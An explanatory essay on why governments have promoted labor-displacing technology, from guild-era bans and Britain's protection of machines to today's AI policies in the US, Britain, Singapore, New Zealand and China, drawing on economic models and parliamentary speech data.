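# Why governments have backed labor-displacing technology, and what followed politically

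## The claim under test and the terms it needs

Labor-displacing technology does work that people were paid to do, so employers need fewer people for that work. Power looms, threshing machines and automatic elevators are examples, and artificial intelligence may turn out to be another. Governments have usually intervened as such machines spread. At various times they have banned the machines, guarded them with troops, subsidized them or ordered their use. Their responses to the people who lost work have ranged from severance pay to prison.

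AI has revived interest in that history because governments in 2026 are promoting it while many of their citizens expect it to leave them worse off. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) starts from the finding that 52 percent of US workers surveyed in 2024 worried about what AI would do to their jobs. Among those who already used AI at work, 42 percent thought it would reduce their future job opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who did not. Some observers conclude that no earlier state promoted a technology expecting it to put its own people out of work.

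The claim has no standard text or single author. The closest published argument is the essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, which holds that no economic shock in modern American history is like the one AI leaders now predict, and cites the warning of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. But that argument is about the size of the shock, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what governments did. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, comes closer to the politics in *On AI* (2026). He complains that full employment is missing from the AI debate, and that Silicon Valley promoted a universal basic income as a way to live with permanently higher joblessness rather than to prevent it. His criticism is still much narrower than a claim about "governments", since it is aimed at technology executives and American politicians.

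*Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes resistance to skill-threatening machines as the historical rule. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey calls the result the technology trap, in which rulers block labor-replacing machines because they fear unrest. This history makes the claim plausible, but "never before" covers two centuries of industrial policy, and a single exception would disprove it.

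### Four claims in one

People who say the present has no precedent can mean at least four things, and evidence that refutes one may not weaken another.

The broadest claim, the support claim, is that states never before backed labor-displacing technology. One well-documented case would refute it, and Britain is the obvious candidate. A column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, draws on Frey to note that British governments sided with inventors against rioting workers, and were the first to do so. A review of Frey's book for FEPS, a European progressive think tank, treats today's consensus in favor of automation as historically exceptional and also describes how Britain protected its machines by force. The support claim therefore looks doubtful, and the open questions are how often states backed such technology and how far they went.

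The more careful foresight claim is that states may have backed such machines, but never knowing that jobs would go. Testing it takes evidence from the time, such as petitions, debates or official forecasts, because a historian's later count of lost jobs can't establish what a minister believed. It also matters whether the minister is supposed to have expected hand weavers to lose their weaving or the country to have fewer jobs in total. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors rapid automation, accepts the first belief and rejects the second. It accepts layoffs for the sake of growth and expects the people laid off to move on, citing official figures in which about 66 percent of displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years had found new ones. (The figure covers layoffs from all causes, and leaves a third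 without work.) A government that reasons this way knows that jobs will go but does not expect mass unemployment. A fair comparison has to apply the same meaning of foresight to past and present governments.

The aim claim is that no state ever named job loss as a goal. Testing it requires telling a goal from a side effect, which is difficult because, as ITIF insists, a rise in productivity means producing the same output with less labor. An official who wants cheaper cotton and accepts that there will be fewer cotton pickers has not made fewer pickers an aim, but an official who writes the smaller number into a plan has. Only a statement in a source such as a statute, plan, budget request or speech can settle whether job loss was a goal.

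The remaining claim, about breadth, is that no state has ever backed a technology that threatens so many occupations at once, including those of its own staff. The best argument for it is in *AI as the next GPT* (Trajtenberg, 2017), where GPT means general purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy. The paper compares the share of workers whom a new technology displaces with the share who find work in occupations that did not exist before. After earlier inventions, the second share was large enough to offset much of the first. According to Trajtenberg, the prevailing view among economists was that AI would displace a larger share than before and that new occupations would employ too few people to make up for it, since AI could presumably do most of the new tasks too.

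History gives that argument some support. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) found that several of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010, but only elevator operators had disappeared largely because of automation. Achieving OpenAI's stated goal of building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" would be a different kind of change. Bessen's count somewhat understates past displacement, because an occupation can lose nine tenths of its workers and still appear in the census.

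More recently, governments have also backed technology that could displace their own employees. Transcend (2026) reported that the US General Services Administration, which runs federal buildings and purchasing, plans to automate one million work hours a year. That is about 500 full-time jobs, at roughly 2,000 hours a year each. The agency had already cut nearly 40 percent of its staff since October 2024, so the software may be covering for those cuts as much as displacing more workers. New York State's LOADinG Act, by contrast, protects public-sector jobs from AI. The Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act* treats the law as an obstacle to cheaper and faster public services.

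The breadth claim, however, is mostly about the technology. If AI threatens more occupations than the tractor did, which is a forecast, then every government that backs AI is doing something unprecedented in this sense, even if its ministers reason exactly as their predecessors did about looms. To show a real difference in politics, one has to argue that breadth changes how states or citizens behave, and two such arguments exist. Trajtenberg argues that voters in rich democracies now expect a say and a share in growth, and that someone laid off in their fifties can expect to live another 25 or 30 years. The second argument concerns rulers. A government that backed looms still needed the labor of everyone the looms did not replace, but the essay series *intelligence curse* argues that once AI can do all the work, states no longer have an incentive to care about ordinary people.

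### Displacing and augmenting

Labor-augmenting technology, the opposite of labor-displacing technology, lets a worker produce more while the employer still needs the worker. In the examples Acemoglu and colleagues give, an electric cable stripper augments an electrician's labor because the electrician finishes sooner but still installs the cable. A robot that installs cable by itself displaces the electrician from that task.

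Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories and say that most technologies combine several. ITIF classifies the tractor as labor-augmenting under this scheme, a few paragraphs after listing it among machines that would be suspect under it for eliminating jobs. Both descriptions fit, because a tractor makes its driver far more productive and a farm with tractors needs fewer drivers than it once needed plowmen.

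Whether a machine that raises output per worker ends up displacing workers depends largely on how much more customers buy. In American cotton mills, output per worker rose nearly 30-fold over the nineteenth century, which on its own would have eliminated most of the jobs. But consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed more than three times as many workers. By the late twentieth century, the same kind of progress was reducing employment. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused part of the later fall.

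Bessen explains the reversal with a short model. If each worker makes A units of cloth and the industry has L workers, output is A times L. Competition keeps the price p equal to the wage divided by A, so cloth gets cheaper as machines improve. If customers buy D(p) units at that price, the industry needs L = D(p)/A workers. Better machines reduce the number of workers needed to make a given amount of cloth, but they also lower the price, which increases sales and adds jobs. The net effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. For each one percent gain in A, employment changes by ε − 1 percent, so better machines add jobs when ε is above one and remove them when it is below one.

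Bessen estimates that ε for cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. A one percent improvement in the machinery therefore raised employment by about 1.1 percent in 1810 but cut it by nearly 1 percent in 1995, though the machinery did the same sort of work in both years. The effect changed because people who own one set of clothes will buy a second when cloth gets cheaper, and later perhaps curtains, but people who already have plenty of both buy hardly any more. Steel and cars went through the same change, and Bessen (2019) concluded in *Automation and Jobs* that today's technologies may likewise shrink some industries and enlarge others.

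The rule assumes that every extra yard of cloth still takes some human labor, which limits how well it applies to AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous*, a simulation from October 2026, drops that assumption and lets firms fill positions with AI workers. By Bessen's arithmetic, a demand elasticity of 1.5 should add jobs, but in the simulation unemployment rose by 7.2 points at that level. It rose by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 at 8, because firms grew enough to place the AI in new positions and keep their people. AI ended up with about a third of the work either way. So demand still determines whether people keep their jobs, but it has to be much more elastic than Bessen's rule implies. Bessen had allowed for the extreme case, writing that where machines replace people completely, demand for the product no longer affects employment.

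A machine can also be a close but incomplete substitute for workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the example of self-checkout machines and cashiers, where a small improvement in the machines can cause a large shift away from cashiers. It adds that even augmenting progress can reduce employment if firms have little room to expand output.

For these reasons, some readers doubt that the distinction is worth having. A *Book review* of Frey's *The Technology Trap* asks whether anyone can tell in advance which technologies will replace workers, or only from job statistics a few decades later. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, raises the same objection to Acemoglu and colleagues, whose policy of promoting worker-friendly AI requires someone to identify it beforehand. The reviewer for FEPS wonders whether the labels mean anything outside a given social and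 economic setting.

These objections are serious for a subsidy program but less so for a historical comparison, because the statistics are often already available. It makes sense to apply the label to an episode, meaning a machine in a particular place and period, and to ask whether employers there came to need fewer people for work they had been paying for. American power looms can then be classified differently in 1820 and in 1990. What officials expected at the time is a separate question, covered by the foresight claim.

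### Degrees of support, and what counts as a precedent

A state can "back" a machine in several ways. Suppose builders in some country want to use a bricklaying machine. The state permits the machine if parliament rejects the bricklayers' union's petition to outlaw it. It protects the machine by law or force if, after some bricklayers begin wrecking machines at night, it makes wrecking a felony and posts soldiers at building sites. It pays for adoption if it refunds half the purchase price, or if a public laboratory designs a better model and gives the drawings away. It names fewer workers as an aim if the housing ministry publishes a five-year plan that calls for 40,000 fewer bricklayers.

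These are degrees of commitment, and a government need not go through them in order. For example, it can pay for a machine that nobody ever attacks. A mechanization campaign is an effort that a government keeps up for years through some mix of law, money, public research and orders. Each degree is evidence against the support claim, but only the last bears directly on the aim claim. Much of today's lobbying is for the lowest degree. ITIF, for example, wants governments to stop prohibiting the wider use of driverless taxis.

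A case counts as a precedent if a state gave one of these kinds of support to a machine, and the machine reduced the number of people employers needed for paid work. A machine that spread without state help does not count, however many jobs it destroyed. The automatic elevator eliminated an entire occupation, but it is relevant here only if a government supported it. A state permits a machine if it has a real choice to forbid it and declines, so silence alone does not count as permission.

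Job loss caused by trade does not count, because opening a country to imports is a different decision from backing a technology. In practice the two causes are hard to separate. Bessen's model tracks American employment well for most of two centuries, but actual jobs fall below its estimates in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, and he attributes the gap to globalization. According to the review of Frey's book, he never shows how much of the loss of American blue-collar work came from machines and how much from imports. Job loss caused by changes in taste does not count either, such as the decline in boardinghouse keepers after 1950 because people stopped wanting boardinghouses.

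The same trouble arises with political consequences, and some of the later evidence deals with it using an instrumental variable, as in a study of English farm riots that its authors summarize in a blog post for LSE. If riots were most common in villages with many machines, the machines may have caused them, or something else, such as low wages, may have encouraged the riots and also affected how many machines farmers bought. An instrumental variable is something that changed how many machines a village got and could affect rioting only through the machines. A village's distance from the only foundry that built them might be one. If villages near the foundry rioted more, the machines are the likely cause. The method's weak point is that researchers have to argue that the variable had no other effect on rioting, and can never fully prove it from the data.

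## What governments now say and do about AI and jobs

Some ministers may promote AI knowing that it will destroy jobs, as people who call today's governments unprecedented usually assume. Others may expect AI to create more jobs than it removes, or may have no view and simply want their country to keep up. Nobody can observe what ministers believe, but their statements in parliament and their published plans are on record. Governments also employ many people, and they decide directly whether software should take over those people's work.

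### What members of parliament propose

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, political scientists Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries range from the United States, Britain and Japan to Kenya, Chile and Singapore, but do not include China. They chose countries whose official records let them separate the speeches and identify each speaker.

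They first searched each country's records for words connected with AI and automation and found 19,411 speeches. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then selected the 5,317 that connected the technology with work. In 3,076 of these the connection was direct, such as a remark about wages. In the rest it was looser, by way of productivity or the capacity of public services. For each speech, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and up to two things the speaker wanted the state to do. The model was not given the speaker's party.

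The proposals fall into four categories. Enablement and investment covers public money for AI, infrastructure, and help for firms that adopt AI. Regulation and restriction ranges from workplace safeguards to bans and robot taxes. Training covers reskilling and education. Compensation includes unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income.

Chueri and Törnberg checked the model's labels against those of human coders. On 538 speeches, it agreed with the main human coder 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. For the proposals, it scored 0.88 on micro-F1, which penalizes both missing and wrongly added labels and equals 1 when two coders match perfectly. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and the score for proposals fell to 0.83. Errors of that size could affect the result for compensation, the rarest category, but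 they can't explain the gap between it and the other categories.

More than half of the proposals called for more AI:

| What speakers wanted | Share of proposals | Most common subject in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling of employees (45.6%) |
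| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support and safety nets (64.0%) |

The figure for regulation overstates how much speakers wanted to stop job losses. Copyright rules do protect the income of writers and musicians, but safeguards against displacement as such made up only 27.2 percent of the category, or about 6 percent of all proposals. If one adds compensation, roughly one proposal in twelve aimed to prevent job losses or to pay for them. (The subjects come from an automatic grouping of speech summaries that Chueri and Törnberg treat as exploratory, so this is a rough number.)

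In speeches that described AI as a threat, displacement and lost income made up 53.1 percent of the content, compared with 19.5 percent for control over workers. But speakers seldom proposed money for the people affected. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have produced a group of losers large and stable enough to organize around that demand. If so, the 2.3 percent could rise quickly once layoffs become visible.

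Speeches about AI and work are also still rare. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of all speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches that covered both therefore rose from roughly one in 500 to one in 175. Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the more worried, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly toward seeing opportunity.

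To compare party families, Chueri and Törnberg fitted a model that predicts how often a party's speeches in a given year contain each view or proposal. It adjusts for the year and gives every country and party its own baseline, so that one unusually pessimistic parliament doesn't distort the result. The families differed much more in how they judged AI's effect on work than in how often they raised the subject. Radical-left parties called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view. Liberal, conservative and Christian-democratic parties called it an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of theirs. So did radical-right parties, even though earlier research has linked exposure to automation with votes for them.

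Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often but proposed enablement more than anything else. Greens mentioned threat more often than opportunity and proposed enablement and regulation equally often. Only the radical left proposed regulation more than anything else. Parties across the spectrum proposed training about equally often, probably because it suits both speakers who want faster adoption and those who worry about layoffs.

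Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favor enablement. The difference remained after Chueri and Törnberg adjusted for party family, country and year, so it isn't just because right-wing parties were in office. It doesn't show that taking office changes a party's views, because ministers have reasons to sound confident when they answer for growth and national strategy, while the opposition has reasons to sound worried. The shares in the table include opposition speeches, so they probably understate how favorable governments are.

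Few politicians seem to have said publicly that they expect AI to cost jobs and want more of it anyway. Speakers who described AI mainly as a threat leaned toward regulation, while those who described it mainly as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted to enable it. But a minister who expected heavy job losses would have little reason to say so in parliament, and speeches don't necessarily reflect policy.

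### What national plans promise workers

Governments admit a little more openly in official plans than in most speeches that some people will lose work. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, promises that AI will complement Americans' work rather than replace it, but it also directs the Labor Department to study job losses from AI and to help pay for rapid retraining of the people affected.

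Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 included a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research by 2030, and the government later agreed with technology companies to train 7.5 million workers in using AI. The government's supporters in parliament sometimes acknowledge that AI displaces workers. In a 2025 speech cited by Chueri and Törnberg, for example, a Labour politician did so and offered support with the transition and free AI training.

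Chueri and Törnberg note that Singapore has made AI adoption central to its economic and workforce strategy. In its December 2023 national strategy, the government set out to raise the number of AI specialists to 15,000. For everyone else, it offers adult education, including a training credit of 4,000 Singapore dollars for citizens aged 40 and over.

All three governments pay for AI adoption, and none names fewer workers in private business as an aim. All three offer training as a remedy. Training helps only if there are other jobs to train for, so a government that relies on it must be assuming that layoffs will be scattered and total employment will stay fairly steady. Their views are therefore close to ITIF's position on foresight, which is that some people will lose their jobs and most of them will find new ones.

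### Governments as employers

Governments are more direct about their own employees. The US General Services Administration (GSA) announced its million-hour automation plan in April 2026, after losing nearly 40 percent of its staff. The *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026), GSA's handbook for other agencies on elimination, optimization and automation (EOA), sets out the goal of shifting one million hours from low-value to high-value work during fiscal years 2026 and 2027. Transcend gave the figure as a million hours every year, as did Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. Spread over two years, the goal equals the work of about 250 full-time employees a year, half of what the annual figure implied.

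By June, GSA had counted about 900,000 hours saved, according to FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use*. Automation accounted for 400,000 of those hours, and the rest came from processes that employees had reported as candidates for improvement. These are the agency's own numbers, and in the playbook GSA describes some of its earlier savings figures as unaudited estimates made before the projects began.

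GSA's statements differ on whether it wants fewer people. Michael Lynch, the deputy administrator, said in April that the plan would "not replace people" but free them for more valuable work, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). In its press release for the playbook, GSA likewise promised employees more time for important duties. In the playbook itself, however, GSA tells executives that the second Trump administration has given agencies a clear mandate to "reduce workforces", and it lists targets for cutting staff and contractors among the goals an agency might set.

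GSA also presents its own finance office as a model. From 2018 to 2020 the office froze hiring, ran 45 projects to simplify its work so that it would need fewer people, and built more than 20 programs to do repetitive clerical tasks. Its staff fell from 450 to 343 as people left and the office deleted vacant posts. GSA says the freeze gave employees an added incentive to automate, and reports that their satisfaction scores rose from 66 to 88 percent while the office certified funds on time more often. GSA mentions no layoffs, but this is still a case of displacement because the office came to need 107 fewer people. Some of that reduction came from reports and reviews that the office stopped producing.

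In the cuts since 2024, by contrast, people left first and automation came afterward to handle their work. GSA describes the same order when it tells agencies to tackle the workload problem that comes with "decreased resources". In its budget request, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification*, GSA pairs lower staffing with processes redesigned around AI. Lynch's assurance that AI would not replace people may therefore be accurate about the software but leave out the 40 percent who had already gone.

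The software hasn't removed the need for new staff. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis* that GSA's procurement arm was planning in November 2026 to hire 1,000 people, mostly for entry-level jobs. That may partly reflect new work, because the administration is moving other agencies' purchasing to GSA. At the Agriculture Department, the staff shortage affects how officials can use AI. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes one of the department's IT officials on the difficulty of having a person supervise the systems when so many staff have left.

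New Zealand's government announced its staff cuts and its AI plans together. On May 19, 2026, Finance Minister Nicola Willis said the government would cut the core public service by 8,700 people, to no more than 55,000 by July 2029, the Miami Herald reported. According to Newsday, the 14 percent cut is part of a plan to save 2.4 billion New Zealand dollars, and Willis would also demand faster uptake of AI across the public sector.

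Willis presented the cuts as a response to AI tools that would give better value for money, according to 1News' *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced* (2026). She thought AI could partly take over tasks including payroll, human resources and answering requests for official information, according to that day's live *Politics Blog* (2026).

The figure of 55,000 public servants looks more like a rule of thumb about the size of the state than an estimate of what AI can do. Willis said that public servants had historically equaled about 1 percent of the population, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs* (2026). New Zealand has about 5.3 million people. Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026), in *The push for a smaller public service*, describe the government as betting that AI can help offset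 the lost jobs, and they think it far from certain that fewer staff and more AI will deliver better value.

New Zealand's government has shown the highest degree of support for using AI to reduce its own staff, because Willis announced a smaller workforce as a target and presented AI as a reason for it. The United States comes close, since its administration wants a smaller federal workforce and GSA recommends automation to achieve it, but GSA's own target is measured in hours rather than jobs. Both governments mainly want to spend less on the state, and AI makes it easier to promise that services won't suffer. Neither has set a comparable target for private employers, whose layoffs would save the government no money and might lose it votes.

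### China

Well before the current AI boom, Chinese local governments named replacing workers in private factories as an aim. From about 2012, officials in Zhejiang province and then in the factory cities of Guangdong promoted robots under the slogan *jiqi huan ren*, "replace people with machines". Dongguan, one of those cities, set aside 200 million yuan a year from 2014 to subsidize factories that bought robots. Its economic bureau later counted 505 factories that had together spent 4.2 billion yuan on robots, intending to replace more than 30,000 workers.

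The campaign is hard to reconcile with the claim that no state ever made job loss a goal, because officials paid for the robots and treated the number of people replaced as a measure of success. Factory owners at the time complained of rising wages and jobs they couldn't fill, so officials may have expected the robots to fill vacancies. That would make the campaign less hostile to workers than its slogan.

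Some workers did lose jobs or pay to robots. Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang (2022) used a survey that followed the same Chinese households over several years, and compared people according to how many robots the industries in their area had installed. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the difference between an average area and one well above average, lowered employment by 7.5 percent and hourly earnings by 9 percent. The losses were largest among less educated workers. The study covers robots in general, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from machines that factories would not have bought without a subsidy.

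China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets for the use of AI but not for staffing. According to Stephen G.'s article *China on AI Job Loss*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the State Council wants AI devices, agents and applications to have spread through more than 70 percent of society by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The wording has also changed, and the plan's first paragraph refers to "human-machine coordination", which means people and intelligent systems completing tasks together.

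Officials have reason to avoid the old slogan. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in mid-2023, and the statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure for several months. Under a new method that excludes students, the rate was 18.9 percent in August 2025. Many rural workers who lost jobs in construction and low-skilled manufacturing now drive for delivery and ride-hailing apps, and robotaxis and drones may compete with them next.

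In November 2025 *Study Times*, the newspaper of the school that trains senior Chinese Communist Party officials, acknowledged that AI was eliminating jobs at an accelerating rate and that the law needed to catch up. It recommended that industries adjust their level of automation to keep employment stable. A spokesperson for the AI company DeepSeek went much further the same month, telling the World Internet Conference that if the AI revolution succeeded, it could replace the vast majority of human jobs. China is a clearer case of foresight than the Western governments, because its officials promote adoption while saying in print that they expect displacement.

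Chinese authorities have also begun to make it more expensive to replace workers with AI. In December 2025, the Beijing labor authorities publicized an arbitration case in which a technology company had eliminated an employee's position because of AI. The company cited a rule on dismissals after a "material change" in circumstances since the contract was signed. The arbitrator ruled that such a change must be unforeseeable and come from outside the company, such as a natural disaster or a new government policy, whereas this company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000) for unlawful termination. The authorities added that employers replacing jobs with AI should first try to change the contract, retrain the employee or offer a transfer.

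State media praised the decision as a benchmark, and a Beijing lawyer whom Stephen G. cites expects it to influence arbitrators in other provinces. The decision doesn't stop companies from adopting AI, or from letting short-term contracts run out and leaving posts empty. Commenters on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, pointed out that most dismissed employees never go to arbitration, partly because they fear that a record of it will deter future employers. A company that loses might pay little more than the severance it already owed.

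If a new government policy can count as a material change, a company that adopted AI to meet an official target under AI+ might argue that it had no real choice. The Beijing case doesn't settle how an arbitrator would treat that argument.

More rules are likely. On January 27, 2026, the labor ministry announced that the government would issue official documents on AI's effects on employment. Delegates to the national legislature have proposed measures ranging from special unemployment insurance to a cap on how many workers a firm may replace. The government has given way to public anger about working conditions before. In 2020 a magazine exposed how delivery apps pushed drivers to break traffic laws, and the next year regulators told the platforms to loosen their time limits and ensure drivers earned at least the minimum wage.

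Money may be the harder problem. Between 2016 and 2020, China's central government committed 100 billion yuan to support an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. In Wuhai, a coal city in Inner Mongolia, the money paid for severance and early retirement while officials attracted chemical plants that hired more people than still worked in the mines. Stephen G. doubts that local governments could do the same for AI, because many are deep in debt and some are behind on paying their own employees. State-owned companies could hire some displaced workers and graduates, as local hiring rules already make them do in some regions, but local governments' debts limit that option too.

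China's national government now pays for AI adoption without stating that it aims to reduce the number of workers, as the United States, Britain and Singapore do in their dealings with private business. It differs from them in how openly its officials discuss displacement and in the legal obstacle to dismissals that Beijing has created. How much that obstacle matters will depend on local officials, who have to both attract business and enforce the labor laws that protect workers.

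## Why rulers stopped banning machines and began to protect them

Officials in Guangdong who paid factories to install robots counted replaced workers as a success. According to Frey, earlier rulers tended to see displaced workers as a danger. In an interview for Aviva Investors' *The Technology Trap* (2019), he dates the technology trap to the period before the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, government support for AI depends on a political change only about two centuries old, and whether that support lasts may depend on what caused the change.

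### The older habit of blocking

Craft guilds, the associations of masters who controlled a trade in a town, opposed inventions that could make their members' skills obsolete. According to Frey, rulers usually took the guilds' side because they feared upheaval. Frey and Rahbari write in *Automation and its enemies* that many European cities banned automatic looms in the seventeenth century for that reason.

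Rulers may also have had a financial reason to ban machines. Brewminate's *The Economics of Medieval and Early Modern Guilds* describes guilds as using legal privileges to earn more than they could have in open competition, and passing part of the extra income to the political elites who granted and enforced those privileges. A ruler who received such payments had reason to ban a loom even without expecting the weavers to riot.

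The most famous story about a ruler rejecting a machine is poorly attested. In the story, the clergyman William Lee showed Elizabeth I his stocking frame, a machine for knitting stockings, in 1589, and she refused him a patent because it would ruin the hand knitters. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* (2012) and the World Bank's *World Development Report* for 2019 both repeat it. *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, traced the citation in *Why Nations Fail* to a village website on which "Lee" recounts his own life in the first person.

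The post traces the queen's words to an 1831 history of the trade by Gravenor Henson, a trade union leader who wanted the government to regulate industry and protect workers' living standards. Henson relied on the memories of three old stocking makers, two of whom had begun their apprenticeships in the early eighteenth century, more than a hundred years after the supposed audience. He also wrote that Lee died of a broken heart in Paris in 1610, but Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) cites records of Lee doing business in Rouen in 1612 and March 1615. The earliest document that mentions Lee is a partnership agreement from 1600. Negley Harte, in an essay on the local history site Woodborough's Heritage, found no evidence that the queen was involved.

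Even in Henson's version, Elizabeth doesn't ban the machine. She refuses to give Lee money or a national monopoly on making stockings, and the hand knitters are only one of her reasons. She had hoped for silk stockings, but the frame made woollen ones. She also thought a monopoly on everyone's stockings was too important to give to one person, and Parliament already resented the monopolies that courtiers held on more than a hundred goods. Lee remained free to use his machine, and in 1609 the London Weavers' Company, a guild, admitted him as a member.

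Later English rulers gave the knitting frame legal standing. The framework knitters petitioned Oliver Cromwell in 1657 and date their company's incorporation to that year. Charles II extended the company's authority to all of England and Wales in 1663. England had about 700 frames in 1669 and 8,000 or 9,000 by 1714. But the historian Margaret Jacob wrote that inventors in this period found it extremely difficult to patent any device they described as saving labor, possibly until the late 1720s. So officials were probably hostile to such devices on the whole, but rulers made exceptions.

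The evidence about Francis I, who ruled Austria until 1835, is much firmer. FEPS notes that he blocked the construction of new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) quotes the historian Jerome Blum on how Francis rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Austria did not get its first steam railway until after he died.

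Francis seems to have worried less about factories displacing artisans than about factories bringing workers together. His officials believed that industry would create a proletariat, which they expected to spread revolutionary ideas, and they preferred to keep people on the land. A railway would have put few craftsmen out of work in any case. Austria is therefore good evidence that a ruler could block machines for fear of unrest, but not that he did so to protect jobs.

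### What changed in Britain

According to Frey, a machine that made cloth more cheaply brought little to a landed aristocracy, and the weavers it displaced might riot. Blocking the machine was the safer choice for rulers as long as both were true.

According to FEPS's summary of Frey's argument, two developments led Britain's rulers to protect machines. A new commercial class profited from machines and had enough influence in Parliament to defend them. Competition with other powers for trade and empire also persuaded the rest of the elite that holding back technology would leave the country vulnerable. Workers petitioned against the machines and rioted, but they had little political power, and the government used the army against them, most famously against the Luddites.

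The review of Frey's book in Stanford Social Innovation Review criticizes him for treating technology as the force that directs politics. The criticism applies less well to this part of his argument, in which political power determines whether machines spread. A more serious problem is that his two causes appeared in Britain at about the same time, so the British case alone can't show how much each mattered. France was on the other side of the same rivalry, yet Britain protected its inventors first, so rivalry alone was probably not enough.

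### Secure rulers, exposed rulers and those in between

British landowners still controlled Parliament when the factories came, and Frey's account doesn't explain why they gave way to manufacturers. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landowners could accept this because they expected to stay in power. Rulers who lose income to a new technology can recover it by taxing the winners, as long as they stay in power. If they lose power, nobody can credibly promise to compensate them. Rulers therefore block a profitable technology when it threatens their hold on power, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the political replacement effect.

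In their model, the ruler begins each period by deciding whether to adopt a new technology. Adoption is free and multiplies the country's output by a factor α greater than one. The citizens then learn how much it would cost them to replace the ruler in that period, and decide whether to do it. A new ruler always adopts the technology. Whoever ends up in power collects a fixed share of output as tax.

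The cost of replacing the ruler is random. Measured as a share of output, it averages μ if the ruler adopted the technology and γμ if the ruler blocked it, and it can be up to 0.5 above or below that average. It can be negative, since citizens may be better off without an incompetent ruler. A higher μ means a more secure ruler. γ is at least one, and a larger γ means that the upheaval from new technology weakens the ruler's position more.

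Citizens keep an adopting ruler if replacement would cost them anything at all, which has a probability of ½ + μ. They keep a blocking ruler only if replacement would cost more than the extra output they would get from a successor, α − 1. The probability of that is ½ + γμ − (α − 1). With probabilities limited to the range from zero to one, the ruler adopts if

α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

The left side is the chance of surviving after adoption multiplied by the larger economy to be taxed, and the right side is the chance of surviving after blocking. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the technology raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1) and that γ is 3:

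| Ruler's position | μ | Survival if adopting | Survival if blocking | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| In between | 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| Secure | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The exposed ruler has no advantage to protect and would be even more likely to fall if he denied citizens the extra output. The secure ruler will survive either way, so he adopts the technology to tax a larger economy. The ruler in between is safe as long as nothing changes, so adoption means giving up certain survival for a 10 percent gain. With these numbers, rulers block the technology whenever μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

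A foreign threat narrows the range of μ in which rulers block new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson add a rival country that is more likely to invade successfully the further the ruler's technology falls behind. If the rival is so far ahead that adopting the technology reduces the danger without removing it, rulers in this illustration block only when μ is between about 0.11 and 0.33. Rulers near either edge of the old range now adopt it.

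Acemoglu and Robinson also consider income that comes with power but doesn't grow with technology, such as what landowners extract from serfs. The more of this income rulers have, the more they lose by being replaced, and the more likely they are to block new technology. A better-educated workforce makes them less likely to block it because educated workers make new industry more productive.

New technology might weaken a ruler in several ways. It may enrich a competing group, as industry enriched the middle classes. It may also make a revolt more likely to succeed. A ruler with limited troops stations them in the regions that usually cause trouble, but new technology creates losers in places nobody can predict, so the ruler has to spread the same troops over the whole country.

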